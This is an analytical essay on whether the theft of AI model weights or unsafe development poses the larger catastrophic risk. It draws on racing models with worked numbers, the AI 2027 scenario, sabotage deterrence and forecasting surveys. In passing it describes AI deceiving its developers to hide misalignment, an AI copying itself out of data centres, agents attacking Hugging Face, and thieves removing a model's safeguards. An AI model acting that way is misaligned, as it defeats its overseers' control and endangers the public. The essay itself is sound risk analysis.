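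Groves accepted so much disclosure in the Smyth Report because he thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical ones. His critics answered that a general outline saves a rival more time than those secrets do. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Gordin's verdict that the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet managers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Stalin decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

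Some scientists went further and argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, which Hiroshima had revealed to everyone. Wellerstein points out that this assumes secrecy was meant to preserve a permanent monopoly. Groves and other well-informed generals wanted to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, and hiding industrial know-how could still do that. An outline helps a government choose what to build, while details help its engineers when they get stuck. The Soviets had both, so their success doesn't show how much each one helped.

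The study suggests that secrecy may also have harmed safety by contributing to America's failure to seriously study the catastrophic risks of thermonuclear war while it was building a large arsenal.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The most important difference between the bomb and AI is that a trained model can be copied. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviets still had to find ore, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product and can check that it works by running it. According to the study, espionage is likely to matter less if developers can reach very powerful AI simply by training larger models with known methods, because there would be fewer ideas worth stealing. That is reasonable for algorithmic secrets, but stealing weights would become more worthwhile, because a thief saves more money when the model was more expensive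 to train.

The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets, which a thief has to understand, check and put to use. Stolen weights could probably save more time than that case suggests. However, weights don't include the researchers' judgement about what to try next, which spies can't easily transfer, so a state could steal an excellent model and still struggle to build its successor.

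In AGI development, the nearest equivalent to uranium is computing power, since a stolen model is of little use without chips. But the history of the uranium monopoly is a reason not to rely on such limits. Gordin recounts that in late 1945 Groves variously estimated that the Soviet Union would need five to 20 years to build a bomb. Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice civilian needs, seize factories in eastern Europe and search Central Asia for ore, and he seems to have ignored spying. Uranium also turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Advanced chips aren't a natural resource, so a limit on them may hold better, but a determined government could take chips from its own companies and concentrate them on one project.

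Private firms now hold most AI secrets, which changes who might steal them. Atomic spies risked decades in prison or death, so few spied for money. Linwei Ding received less than a year in prison for his theft from Google. The study predicts that money will be a stronger motive in AI, alongside nationalism and the belief that software should be open. Companies have no equivalent of government security clearances, but excluding people because of their origins can backfire. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missile systems for China.

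Firms find it easier to keep research secret than Szilard's colleagues did, because a company can profit from an unpublished method, while a physicist's career depended on publishing. It is harder for separate groups to agree to keep quiet together. Szilard failed to get such an agreement in 1939, even though only two laboratories were doing the crucial experiment. Breit got one the following year, among people who feared the same enemy.

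Nuclear history also has no example of a stolen weapon that might pursue its own aims. If the Soviets had copied the design badly, the bomb would probably have failed to explode properly, whereas a badly safeguarded AGI could be very capable and act against its owner. Hall later defended his spying by saying that the world had been in great danger while only one side had the bomb. His argument depends on each government controlling its own weapons. Someone could make the same argument for stealing an AGI that reliably obeys its owner, but if nobody can control the system, a second copy adds another chance of disaster without restraining the first.

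## Does theft make an unsafe AGI more likely?

Theft probably makes an unsafe AGI more likely, in two ways. The thief can run a powerful system without its developer's safeguards. The victim also loses some or all of its lead, and a developer with a competitor close behind has less time for safety work. The size of the increase depends on how the victim would have used its lead and on what the thief can do with the stolen work.

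### How a shorter lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It doesn't discuss theft, but theft changes one of the most important quantities in its model, the gap between the leader and the next team.

In this racing model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

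Every team values its own success at 1, a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

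*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*

which is the same as *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1 to win, and it can expect 0.1 from letting the leader win, so it doesn't cut that far. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.2, which is better than the 0.12 it would get by losing. If the second team steals enough to halve the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the theft also raised enmity to 1, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

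Nobody can measure a real lead or real enmity in these units, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The formula also implies that some thefts do no harm. A leader that is ahead by 2 can lose half its lead and still choose complete safety.

The leader can react only to a theft it knows about. Suppose a theft cuts its lead from 0.4 to 0.2, but the leader doesn't notice and keeps its safety at 0.5. A thief who knows this can win with a safety just under 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster slightly more than 70%. In this example, an undetected theft is therefore almost as dangerous as a detected one, but the thief, rather than the leader, finishes first and cuts corners.

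Real companies also make their caution depend on their lead, as Anthropic does in its current policy on pausing. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from these measures. A longer lead would improve safety only if the leading company used some of the extra time for safety work.

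### Which competitor is close enough to matter?

In the racing model, when more than two teams know one another's capabilities, the leader worries only about the team immediately behind it. This weakens the case that theft makes an unsafe AGI more likely, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now so close that a Chinese company could steal a great deal without becoming the leader's nearest competitor.

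However, Armstrong and colleagues gave every pair of teams the same enmity. If enmity can differ, each competitor limits the leader's safety to *D*/*e*, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose an American company leads another American company by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.1, and a foreign state by 0.4, with an enmity of 0.8. The American competitor would allow complete safety, but the foreign state limits safety to 0.5, and a theft that halves the foreign state's gap lowers that limit to 0.25. If the enmity between the American companies were also 0.8, their rivalry would already limit safety to 0.125, and the same theft would not change that limit.

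So the effect of theft on the victim depends partly on whether American companies fear a foreign state much more than they fear each other. For two nearly equal leaders with high enmity, the racing model would predict almost no safety, but in 2026 both companies gave up several weeks for safety. This suggests that their enmity towards each other is fairly low, or that the model is too pessimistic.

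### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

A spy may only report how far a project has got, without stealing anything. Armstrong and colleagues examined the effect of such knowledge by comparing races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. In their model, each team's capability is random, between 0 and some maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

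Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has less reason to gamble. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong leader cuts corners if its competitor is just behind. A spy's report could therefore make a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, though the comparison isn't exact because spying may inform only one side.

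Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the racing model more realistic by adding luck. In their version, the team with the higher score wins with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × gap))

where the gap is the difference in scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If the gap is 0.2, the better team wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better team always wins and the formula *s* = *D*/*e* returns.

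The conclusion about information changes when luck helps decide who wins. If a small advantage barely improves a team's chances, the team gains little by cutting corners, so even a close race can be fairly safe. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge was safer because teams that discovered a large gap competed less hard.

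Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as research nears completion and everyone can see which steps remain. They cite the atomic bomb, where estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but by 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining time well. If AGI follows this pattern, losing half a lead to theft would do more damage near the end than today. They left espionage to future research, so this last point is an inference from their results.

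### The stolen model in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, in which theft shortens OpenBrain's lead. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. OpenBrain has reached SL3 on RAND's security scale, roughly the level at which insiders placed OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026.

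In the story, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. So China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. They wait until February 2027, then steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's work on better algorithms.

OpenBrain detects the theft, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

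By August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI makes research on algorithms 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times faster. Two months at OpenBrain's rate amount to about four years of ordinary progress on algorithms, so the gap in capability may have grown even though the gap in time has shrunk. With so short a gap in time, OpenBrain could still lose the lead if it paused for several months.

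OpenBrain later faces that decision when its researchers discover that its newest AI has been lying about research that could expose its misalignment. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company returns to a less capable model and brings in outside researchers, who help it build an aligned successor. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the theft increases the competitive pressure by reducing the American lead.

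The story makes the mechanism easy to understand, but it can't show how likely the theft is or how much difference it would make. OpenBrain is already hurrying before the theft, and most of its leaders put the burden of proof on those who think the AI is dangerous. They would also lose power by slowing down. They might have taken the same risk even with a six-month lead, in which case the theft only gave them a better excuse for it.

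The effect of theft on the leader is harder to isolate in AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors when DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2. If OpenBrain feared all its competitors equally, the American ones would already be putting it under heavy pressure.

### Running the copy without its safeguards

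A thief can also build an unsafe system without affecting the victim's decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that whoever has the weights can modify the model, remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's oversight.

A thief who copies an AGI's weights doesn't get the safeguards built into the developer's computer systems, such as monitoring, checks on users and limits on what an agent is allowed to access. Habits that the developer trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, do come with the weights, but the thief can train them away. A copy of a well-aligned AGI might start out well aligned too, but the thief would want it to serve different people and probably to become more capable. Further training could damage its alignment in ways that the thief's staff wouldn't know how to detect.

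A government that steals an AGI has some reasons to be careful. It wants the AGI to obey, and may worry that the original developer has tampered with it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have put backdoors in their weights, whether or not this is true. A thief who believed this might spend longer testing the stolen model, but might not if it feared losing the race.

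In the original racing model this second system does no harm, because only the winner builds anything. In reality, two developers can each cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a thief's copy has a 40% chance, and treat the two as independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 46%

If the victim were as careless as the thief, the theft would raise the total risk from 40% to 64%, which is still a large increase but smaller than the one from 10% to 46%. The true totals could be lower because the two risks wouldn't be independent, since the copy could have the same flaws as the original.

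Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing team's tests contribute to the danger. They found that each team then invests less in safety, because its own care protects it less. A developer that expects a thief to run a reckless copy may likewise see less point in delaying its own release.

### What if the thief has too few chips?

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace after the theft, mainly because it has about half as much computing power. Russian spies in the story regularly steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no serious AGI project that could use them. A developer that keeps improving its models could regain its lead over such a thief within months.

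Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to create models and the models' scores on standard tests, and conclude that controlling chips would severely limit what terrorists and small hostile states could do. That is persuasive for groups that have to train their own models, but a group that steals the weights benefits from the computing power the victim has already spent.

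A shortage of chips therefore limits how many copies the thief can run and how fast it can build a successor, which is a good reason to doubt that theft would let a poorly equipped state win a long race. The shortage does less to reduce the danger from the stolen system itself, because a thief might need only enough chips to run it once without adequate safeguards.

### Could spying calm a frightened rival?

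A state that overestimates its rival may take risks that accurate intelligence would have made unnecessary. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it had he known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as another example. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, it already had 40.

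Intelligence that a rival is less of a threat than feared may prevent a race if it arrives early, but these cases also show that it is much less likely to stop one already under way. The Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after it discovered that it was ahead. By then, the people running each programme had reasons to continue besides the original fear.

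Information about each other's progress could help states or companies that are trying to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a rising safety threshold and share the danger of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a cautious pace. A developer could supply some of this information by disclosing its progress, though disclosure also has risks.

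Stealing weights is different from learning what a competitor can do, but it might also make a state less likely to take safety risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simulated race led people to choose unsafe development over safe development. However, a theft could put the victim under the same pressure to catch up, and governments may behave differently from people playing a game.

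Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. They found that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Theft could let it catch up. In an earlier version of this work, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a wide gap increased the danger when hostility was high and reduced it when hostility was low. A very hostile rival that is far behind might therefore become less reckless if theft narrowed the gap.

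The United States and China could fit that case if each came to find the other's victory intolerable. But a discovered theft would probably also increase their hostility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research. The calming effect is possible, but it depends on the thief feeling reassured and the victim not panicking.

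The victim of a theft could choose not to speed up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If leaders accepted this, they might respond to a theft by negotiating. So the pressure to speed up after a theft depends on what governments believe about winning the race, as well as on how much was stolen.

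### Would the threat of sabotage deter reckless projects?

A state that can get into an AI project to steal from it can probably also damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability could prevent a reckless race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts with a state watching a rival rush towards superintelligence. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be able to dominate every other country. Either way, the watching state has a strong reason to disable the project, so a government that expects to be sabotaged has little to gain from trying to win.

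The possible responses become more severe as the danger grows. A state begins with espionage, then secretly disrupts training or steals weights. It might then openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, bomb them or their power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance what would provoke each response. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

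The proposal addresses a real problem with voluntary pauses. Military leaders want many of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and each side may suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who dread defeat would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of their AI. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

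However, sabotage that only slows the leader has the same effect in the racing model as theft, because it shortens the lead. Sabotage helps only if it stops the dangerous project for long enough, or if both sides believe the threat of sabotage and hold back. A failed attack could make the race closer and more hostile.

Timing is another difficulty, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a data centre is training an ordinary product or an AI that is about to automate AI research. A state must then either risk attacking a harmless project or wait for clear evidence that may come too late. Inspections could help, but rivals would have to agree to them while threatening to destroy each other's most valuable equipment.

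Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, which makes covert action less likely to start a diplomatic crisis. But a developer that blames its own software for the failure won't know there is a threat. It could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. Saboteurs who alter the training data or the weights without stopping the project might produce a model that behaves in ways neither side expects.

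Threatened projects can also try to protect themselves, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A rich government might pay anyway if it thought superintelligence would decide its future. Destroying a data centre also wouldn't erase copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

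As a safety measure, MAIM's most serious weakness is that it threatens careful projects as well as careless ones. A well-controlled superintelligence would still frighten its owner's rivals, so better safeguards wouldn't protect the project from attack. Deterrence could give alignment researchers more time by delaying everyone, but it gives a developer a reason to use that time well only if rivals can recognise good safeguards and agree to leave a safe project alone.

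Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend trying to make AI companies secure against superpowers. They argue that doing so would take years, drive away foreign researchers and provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent. But their proposal doesn't require weights to be easy to steal. A state could threaten a data centre's power or cooling without being able to copy the weights, so companies could protect them much better without removing the deterrent.

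## How can the likelihoods of the two threats be compared?

The "more likely" threat could mean the one that is more probable or the one that adds more to the chance of catastrophe. These may be different threats. For example, a state might be very likely to steal a model but add little danger, because the developer was about to do something just as reckless. The threats also overlap, because a disaster caused by a thief's unsafe AGI could count towards both.

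### Measuring what espionage adds

To avoid counting the same disaster twice, one can compare the risk with and without a theft:

added risk = P(theft) × [P(catastrophe if theft) − P(catastrophe if no theft)]

P stands for probability. The total risk is this amount plus P(catastrophe if no theft), the risk that would remain if spies never succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has an 80% chance of stealing the leading project's work. If that project is careless, the chance of catastrophe might be 20% without a theft and 25% after one. Espionage then adds 0.8 × (25 − 20) = 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the leading project is safe, the chance might be 5% without a theft and 25% after one, so espionage adds 0.8 × (25 − 5) = 16 points.

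| Leading project | Risk if theft is impossible | Risk if theft is 80% likely | Added by espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Safe | 5% | 21% | 16 points |

So the espionage threat matters most when the leading project is safe. With these numbers, espionage makes up more than half of the total risk only if the leading project's own risk is below about 11%. That threshold changes little with the chance of theft, from about 8% if theft is 50% likely to 12.5% if it is certain. People who disagree about the two threats would therefore learn more from arguing about how safe the leading project is than about whether spies will succeed.

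The careless case also shows how easy it is to blame spies for too much of the risk. Theft comes before 20 (80% of 25%) of the 24 percentage points of risk, but 16 of those 20 would exist without it. Counting every disaster that follows a theft would attribute five-sixths of the risk to espionage, which causes only one-sixth.

The total risk also can't be divided neatly between the two threats. Making the leader safe lowers it from 24% to 21%, and preventing theft lowers it from 24% to 20%, but doing both lowers it to 5%. Theft undoes most of the benefit of a careful developer's work, which is the situation Jeffrey Ladish had in mind when he warned that a failure to secure weights would undermine work on alignment.

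All of this assumes that the risk after a theft is 25% whoever the victim was. That makes sense if the first AGI determines what happens to everyone and the thief builds it. But if the thief's system poses its own independent 20% risk of catastrophe in addition to the risk from the victim's, espionage adds about 13 percentage points when the leader is careless and 15 when it is safe. Espionage still accounts for a larger share of the total risk when the leader is safe (75% compared with 39%), but theft from a careless project is no longer a minor problem. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the first AGI would determine what happens to everyone, and nobody has evidence that resolves this.

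### Does espionage need too many things to go wrong?

One argument for worrying more about unsafe developers is that a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, while the worst harm from espionage requires a safe project in the lead, a successful theft and a thief able to use what it stole. If these three conditions had chances of 30%, 80% and 50%, the chance of all three would be 12%. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41%.

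This comparison is a bit unfair, because almost any threat looks less likely when it is split into more steps. A careless developer also has to reach AGI, its safeguards have to fail, and the system has to do irreversible damage before anyone stops it. The argument therefore depends on how well each step is supported. The 41% figure also assumes that developers fail independently. They hire from the same pool of people and use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake. If they always failed or succeeded together, the chance of at least one failing would be 10%, however many there were.

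**A safe leader** is the least likely of the three steps today, since no current developer meets the strictest standard for safeguards. Espionage can still do harm without a safe leader, though the harm would be smaller. If there were a 10% chance that the leader was safe when AGI arrived, espionage would contribute 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.2 points to a total of 23.7%, using the numbers in the table.

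**A successful theft.** A determined state would probably succeed, although security has improved at some companies. In expert discussions that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised in January, participants worried that many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. They thought this left the laboratories open to intruders, insiders and undetected break-ins.

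**A thief able to use the model.** China has capable developers. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had attracted attention for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent. Early praise for a new model is weak evidence, and Opus 4.8 wasn't the most capable American model, but developers who can build something comparable could certainly run a stolen model.

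However, theft matters less when the state that steals is already skilled at building AI. If its companies are a few months behind, it gains only those months, and it might have soon built its own unsafe AGI anyway. A state that is far behind gains much more time but may lack the chips and staff to use the model. The most dangerous thief is probably a state between these two, which has enough computing power to run and improve the model but couldn't quickly build one itself.

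The three steps also aren't independent, so multiplying their separate chances understates the danger of espionage. A state with no chips has less reason to steal weights, so a state that does steal them is more likely than average to be able to use them.

Other connections make espionage less dangerous. A company that takes alignment seriously may take security seriously too. If a safe leader had only a 40% chance of having its work stolen, espionage would add 8 points in the table instead of 16. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), and several respondents said that poor cybersecurity makes both the theft of weights and the loss of control over AI more likely. If they are right, thefts will happen most often at developers that were already dangerous, where theft adds the fewest points in the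 table.

Only the first step of the structural argument remains. For now, espionage adds less risk than unsafe development, mainly because there is no safe leader to steal from. The argument would be much weaker if a careful project took a clear lead, which many people working on AI safety are trying to bring about.

### What forecasts of theft measure

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) explains the security assumptions behind *AI 2027*. He chose the date of the theft in that scenario to fit a detailed story, and he doesn't give a probability for it.

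He also published polls that informed the story. At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state "will most likely" steal a leading American company's model weights before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. That means 78% of them agreed, not that a theft is 78% likely. If those 21 each thought a theft was 60% likely and the other six thought it was 30% likely, the average estimate for the whole group would be 53%. People who attend such a workshop know more than most about security, and probably also worry more about it.

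In a second session, in January 2025, a group of ten did give probabilities. They imagined a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, chosen to avoid infiltration, and put the chance that it would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person at 51%. They put the chance at 32% for a Chinese project.

The 51% estimate implies a higher rate of infiltration than Jacob Coxon's 90% for spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. By the same calculation, 51% works out at about one person in 280, while Coxon's 90% works out at about one in 2,200 for a company of 5,000. Both estimates could be reasonable, because top researchers on a government project would be more attractive targets than ordinary employees. Neither estimate covers the chance that a spy would succeed in stealing anything.

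The same ten people gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft of weights within a month. Many public forecasts depend on someone discovering the theft, so this estimate affects how to read them.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has several questions about leaked or stolen model weights. One from 2022, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, concerned OPT-175B, a language model from Meta. The 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would make its weights public by the start of 2023, and none did. The question covered only public release, so a spy who secretly copied the weights wouldn't have changed the result.

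The low number also covers just one model for about eight months. If ten models each had the same independent 1% risk in every eight-month period, the chance of losing at least one of them over five years would be about 53%. The industry as a whole can therefore face a large risk even if the risk to one model in one year is tiny.

Another question, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...*, covers the whole industry until 2030, but it is about whether weights will be "stolen or leaked", so a careless employee's leak could count even if no foreign government was involved.

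Weights could also get out without a human thief. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had taken any of OpenAI's weights. A simple count of stolen weights would include such a case, but it belongs with unsafe development because the developer would have failed to contain its own system.

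Dean expects this kind of loss to become much easier. He puts the chance that his fictional American company's best AI could copy itself out of the company's data centres at under 1% in December 2026 and 30% a year later. These are the chances that an attempt would succeed, so the probability of an escape also depends on whether the AI tries. For the later figure, he assumes an AI that speeds up AI research a thousandfold, so it can't be used as a forecast for a world where progress is slower.

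### What forecasts of catastrophe measure

Estimates of catastrophe vary even more, partly because people define the word so differently. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the same panel's median was 5% by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly.

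The practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, most of whom had worked for the US government, show a similar gap. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. But only 26% put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more. Evidently, many of them either think people could lose control of an AI without millions dying or had a fairly mild loss of control in mind.

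Those answers may be out of date, because the survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The participants came from professional networks, and 111 of the 350 invitees took part, so they don't represent national security officials in general.

When practitioners in this survey ranked the top threats from AI to American security, 72% put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological weapons or cyberattacks, in their top three. Only 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. This ranking doesn't show that practitioners think theft is the larger danger, because an enemy could misuse a model it had built, bought or downloaded.

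*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered a wider range of harms. In it, 272 experts judged five of 24 risks to have a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with practical countermeasures. Two of these could result from either a careless developer or a thief: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The others were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

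The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, there would be a 71% chance that at least one became catastrophic. The categories more likely overlap, since a cyberattack, for example, may also be a case of dangerous capabilities. Adding up estimates for separate kinds of harm would then count the same catastrophe several times, just as including a thief's unsafe AGI under both threats would count it twice.

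### Why the estimates don't combine

Multiplying a figure for theft from one source by a figure for catastrophe from another doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe caused by theft. Using 78% and 10%, for instance, would give 7.8%, but that treats theft as the cause of the whole 10%, when most of that risk might exist without any spies. The 78% also isn't a probability, and the two figures come from different people thinking about different dates.

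The formula requires the same people to estimate the risk of catastrophe twice, once assuming a theft and once assuming none. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for the speed of progress. It described one future in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 in the slow future, and 10% in the rapid one. An equivalent pair of estimates for theft and no theft would be more useful than any of the forecasts of theft above.

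Even that would need careful wording, because a state is more likely to steal AI when AI is powerful, and powerful AI is more dangerous anyway. Suppose that the slow and rapid futures are equally likely, with the experts' 2% and 10% risks, and that a theft happens 20% of the time in the slow future and 80% of the time in the rapid one. Suppose also that theft makes no difference at all to the risk. A forecaster who was simply asked about futures with and without a theft should still answer

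with a theft: (0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 8.4%

without a theft: (0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 3.6%

The forecaster's estimate of the risk would more than double even if theft had no effect on it, because hearing about a theft makes the forecaster think the rapid future is more likely. A better question would hold everything else constant. The forecaster would consider a particular developer shortly before it finishes an AGI, with specified safeguards and a specified lead, and estimate the chance of catastrophe if a state copies the weights that night and if it doesn't.

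## Should alignment research be published?

Most alignment research should probably be published, because a safety method protects people only if whoever builds AGI knows about it. The main exceptions are findings that would also make AI much more capable, and details that would help someone get past a working safeguard. Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a finding will advance capabilities, and in 2018 concern about this led MIRI to stop publishing most of its work.

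### The case for publishing

The LessWrong essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should publish their alignment methods, including the code, training procedures and tests, while keeping their capability research private. Suppose American researchers find a better way to detect when a model is lying. If the government classifies it, rival states carry on building less safe systems, and an accident with any of them could harm everyone. Publishing it makes the rivals' systems safer, and the essay argues that the United States keeps its advantage because the method doesn't help anyone train a larger model.

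The essay goes too far when it claims that sharing alignment research has no strategic downside. An army has little use for an autonomous system that might ignore its orders, so a method that makes systems obey reliably has military value. It would also help a government use AI to police its citizens, which is one of the dangers the essay says openness could reduce. The essay acknowledges that some methods improve both alignment and capability. For those, it proposes leaving out the details that help capability, and accepting a small disadvantage where that is impossible.

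The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which precautions slow a team down, can help to show who benefits from sharing. Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2, that enmity is 0.8, and that a new alignment method halves the delay that precautions cause. A team with the method then has a score equal to its capability minus half its safety, *s*. If only the leader has the method, the second team can overtake only with a safety just below *s*/2 − 0.2. It has no reason to overtake as long as

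*s*/2 − 0.2 ≤ 0.2 × *s*

so the leader can choose a safety of up to 0.67. The same reasoning gives the other results:

| Who has the method | Chance that the winner's AI works as intended |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% |
| Only the second team | 22% |
| Both teams | 50% |
| Only the leader | 67% |

An independent institute that discovers the method therefore doubles the chance of a good outcome by publishing it rather than keeping it secret. A developer that is sure of its lead does better to keep the method secret, because having sole use of it has the same effect as a longer lead. But OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that neither can be sure. If a developer is equally likely to be first or second, the chance of a good outcome is about 44% if it keeps the method secret and 50% if it shares it. The model also leaves out the losing team's AI. If both teams finish their systems, a method that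 the leader keeps secret can't help make the second system safe, which strengthens the case for sharing.

However, publishing a method doesn't make anyone use it. In the cheating tests of December 2026, models from xAI and Google did far worse than OpenAI's. xAI and Google may not know how to fix the problem, or they may not have made it a priority. Publication helps only if they don't know how, although it would also let a government require a method that every company can obtain.

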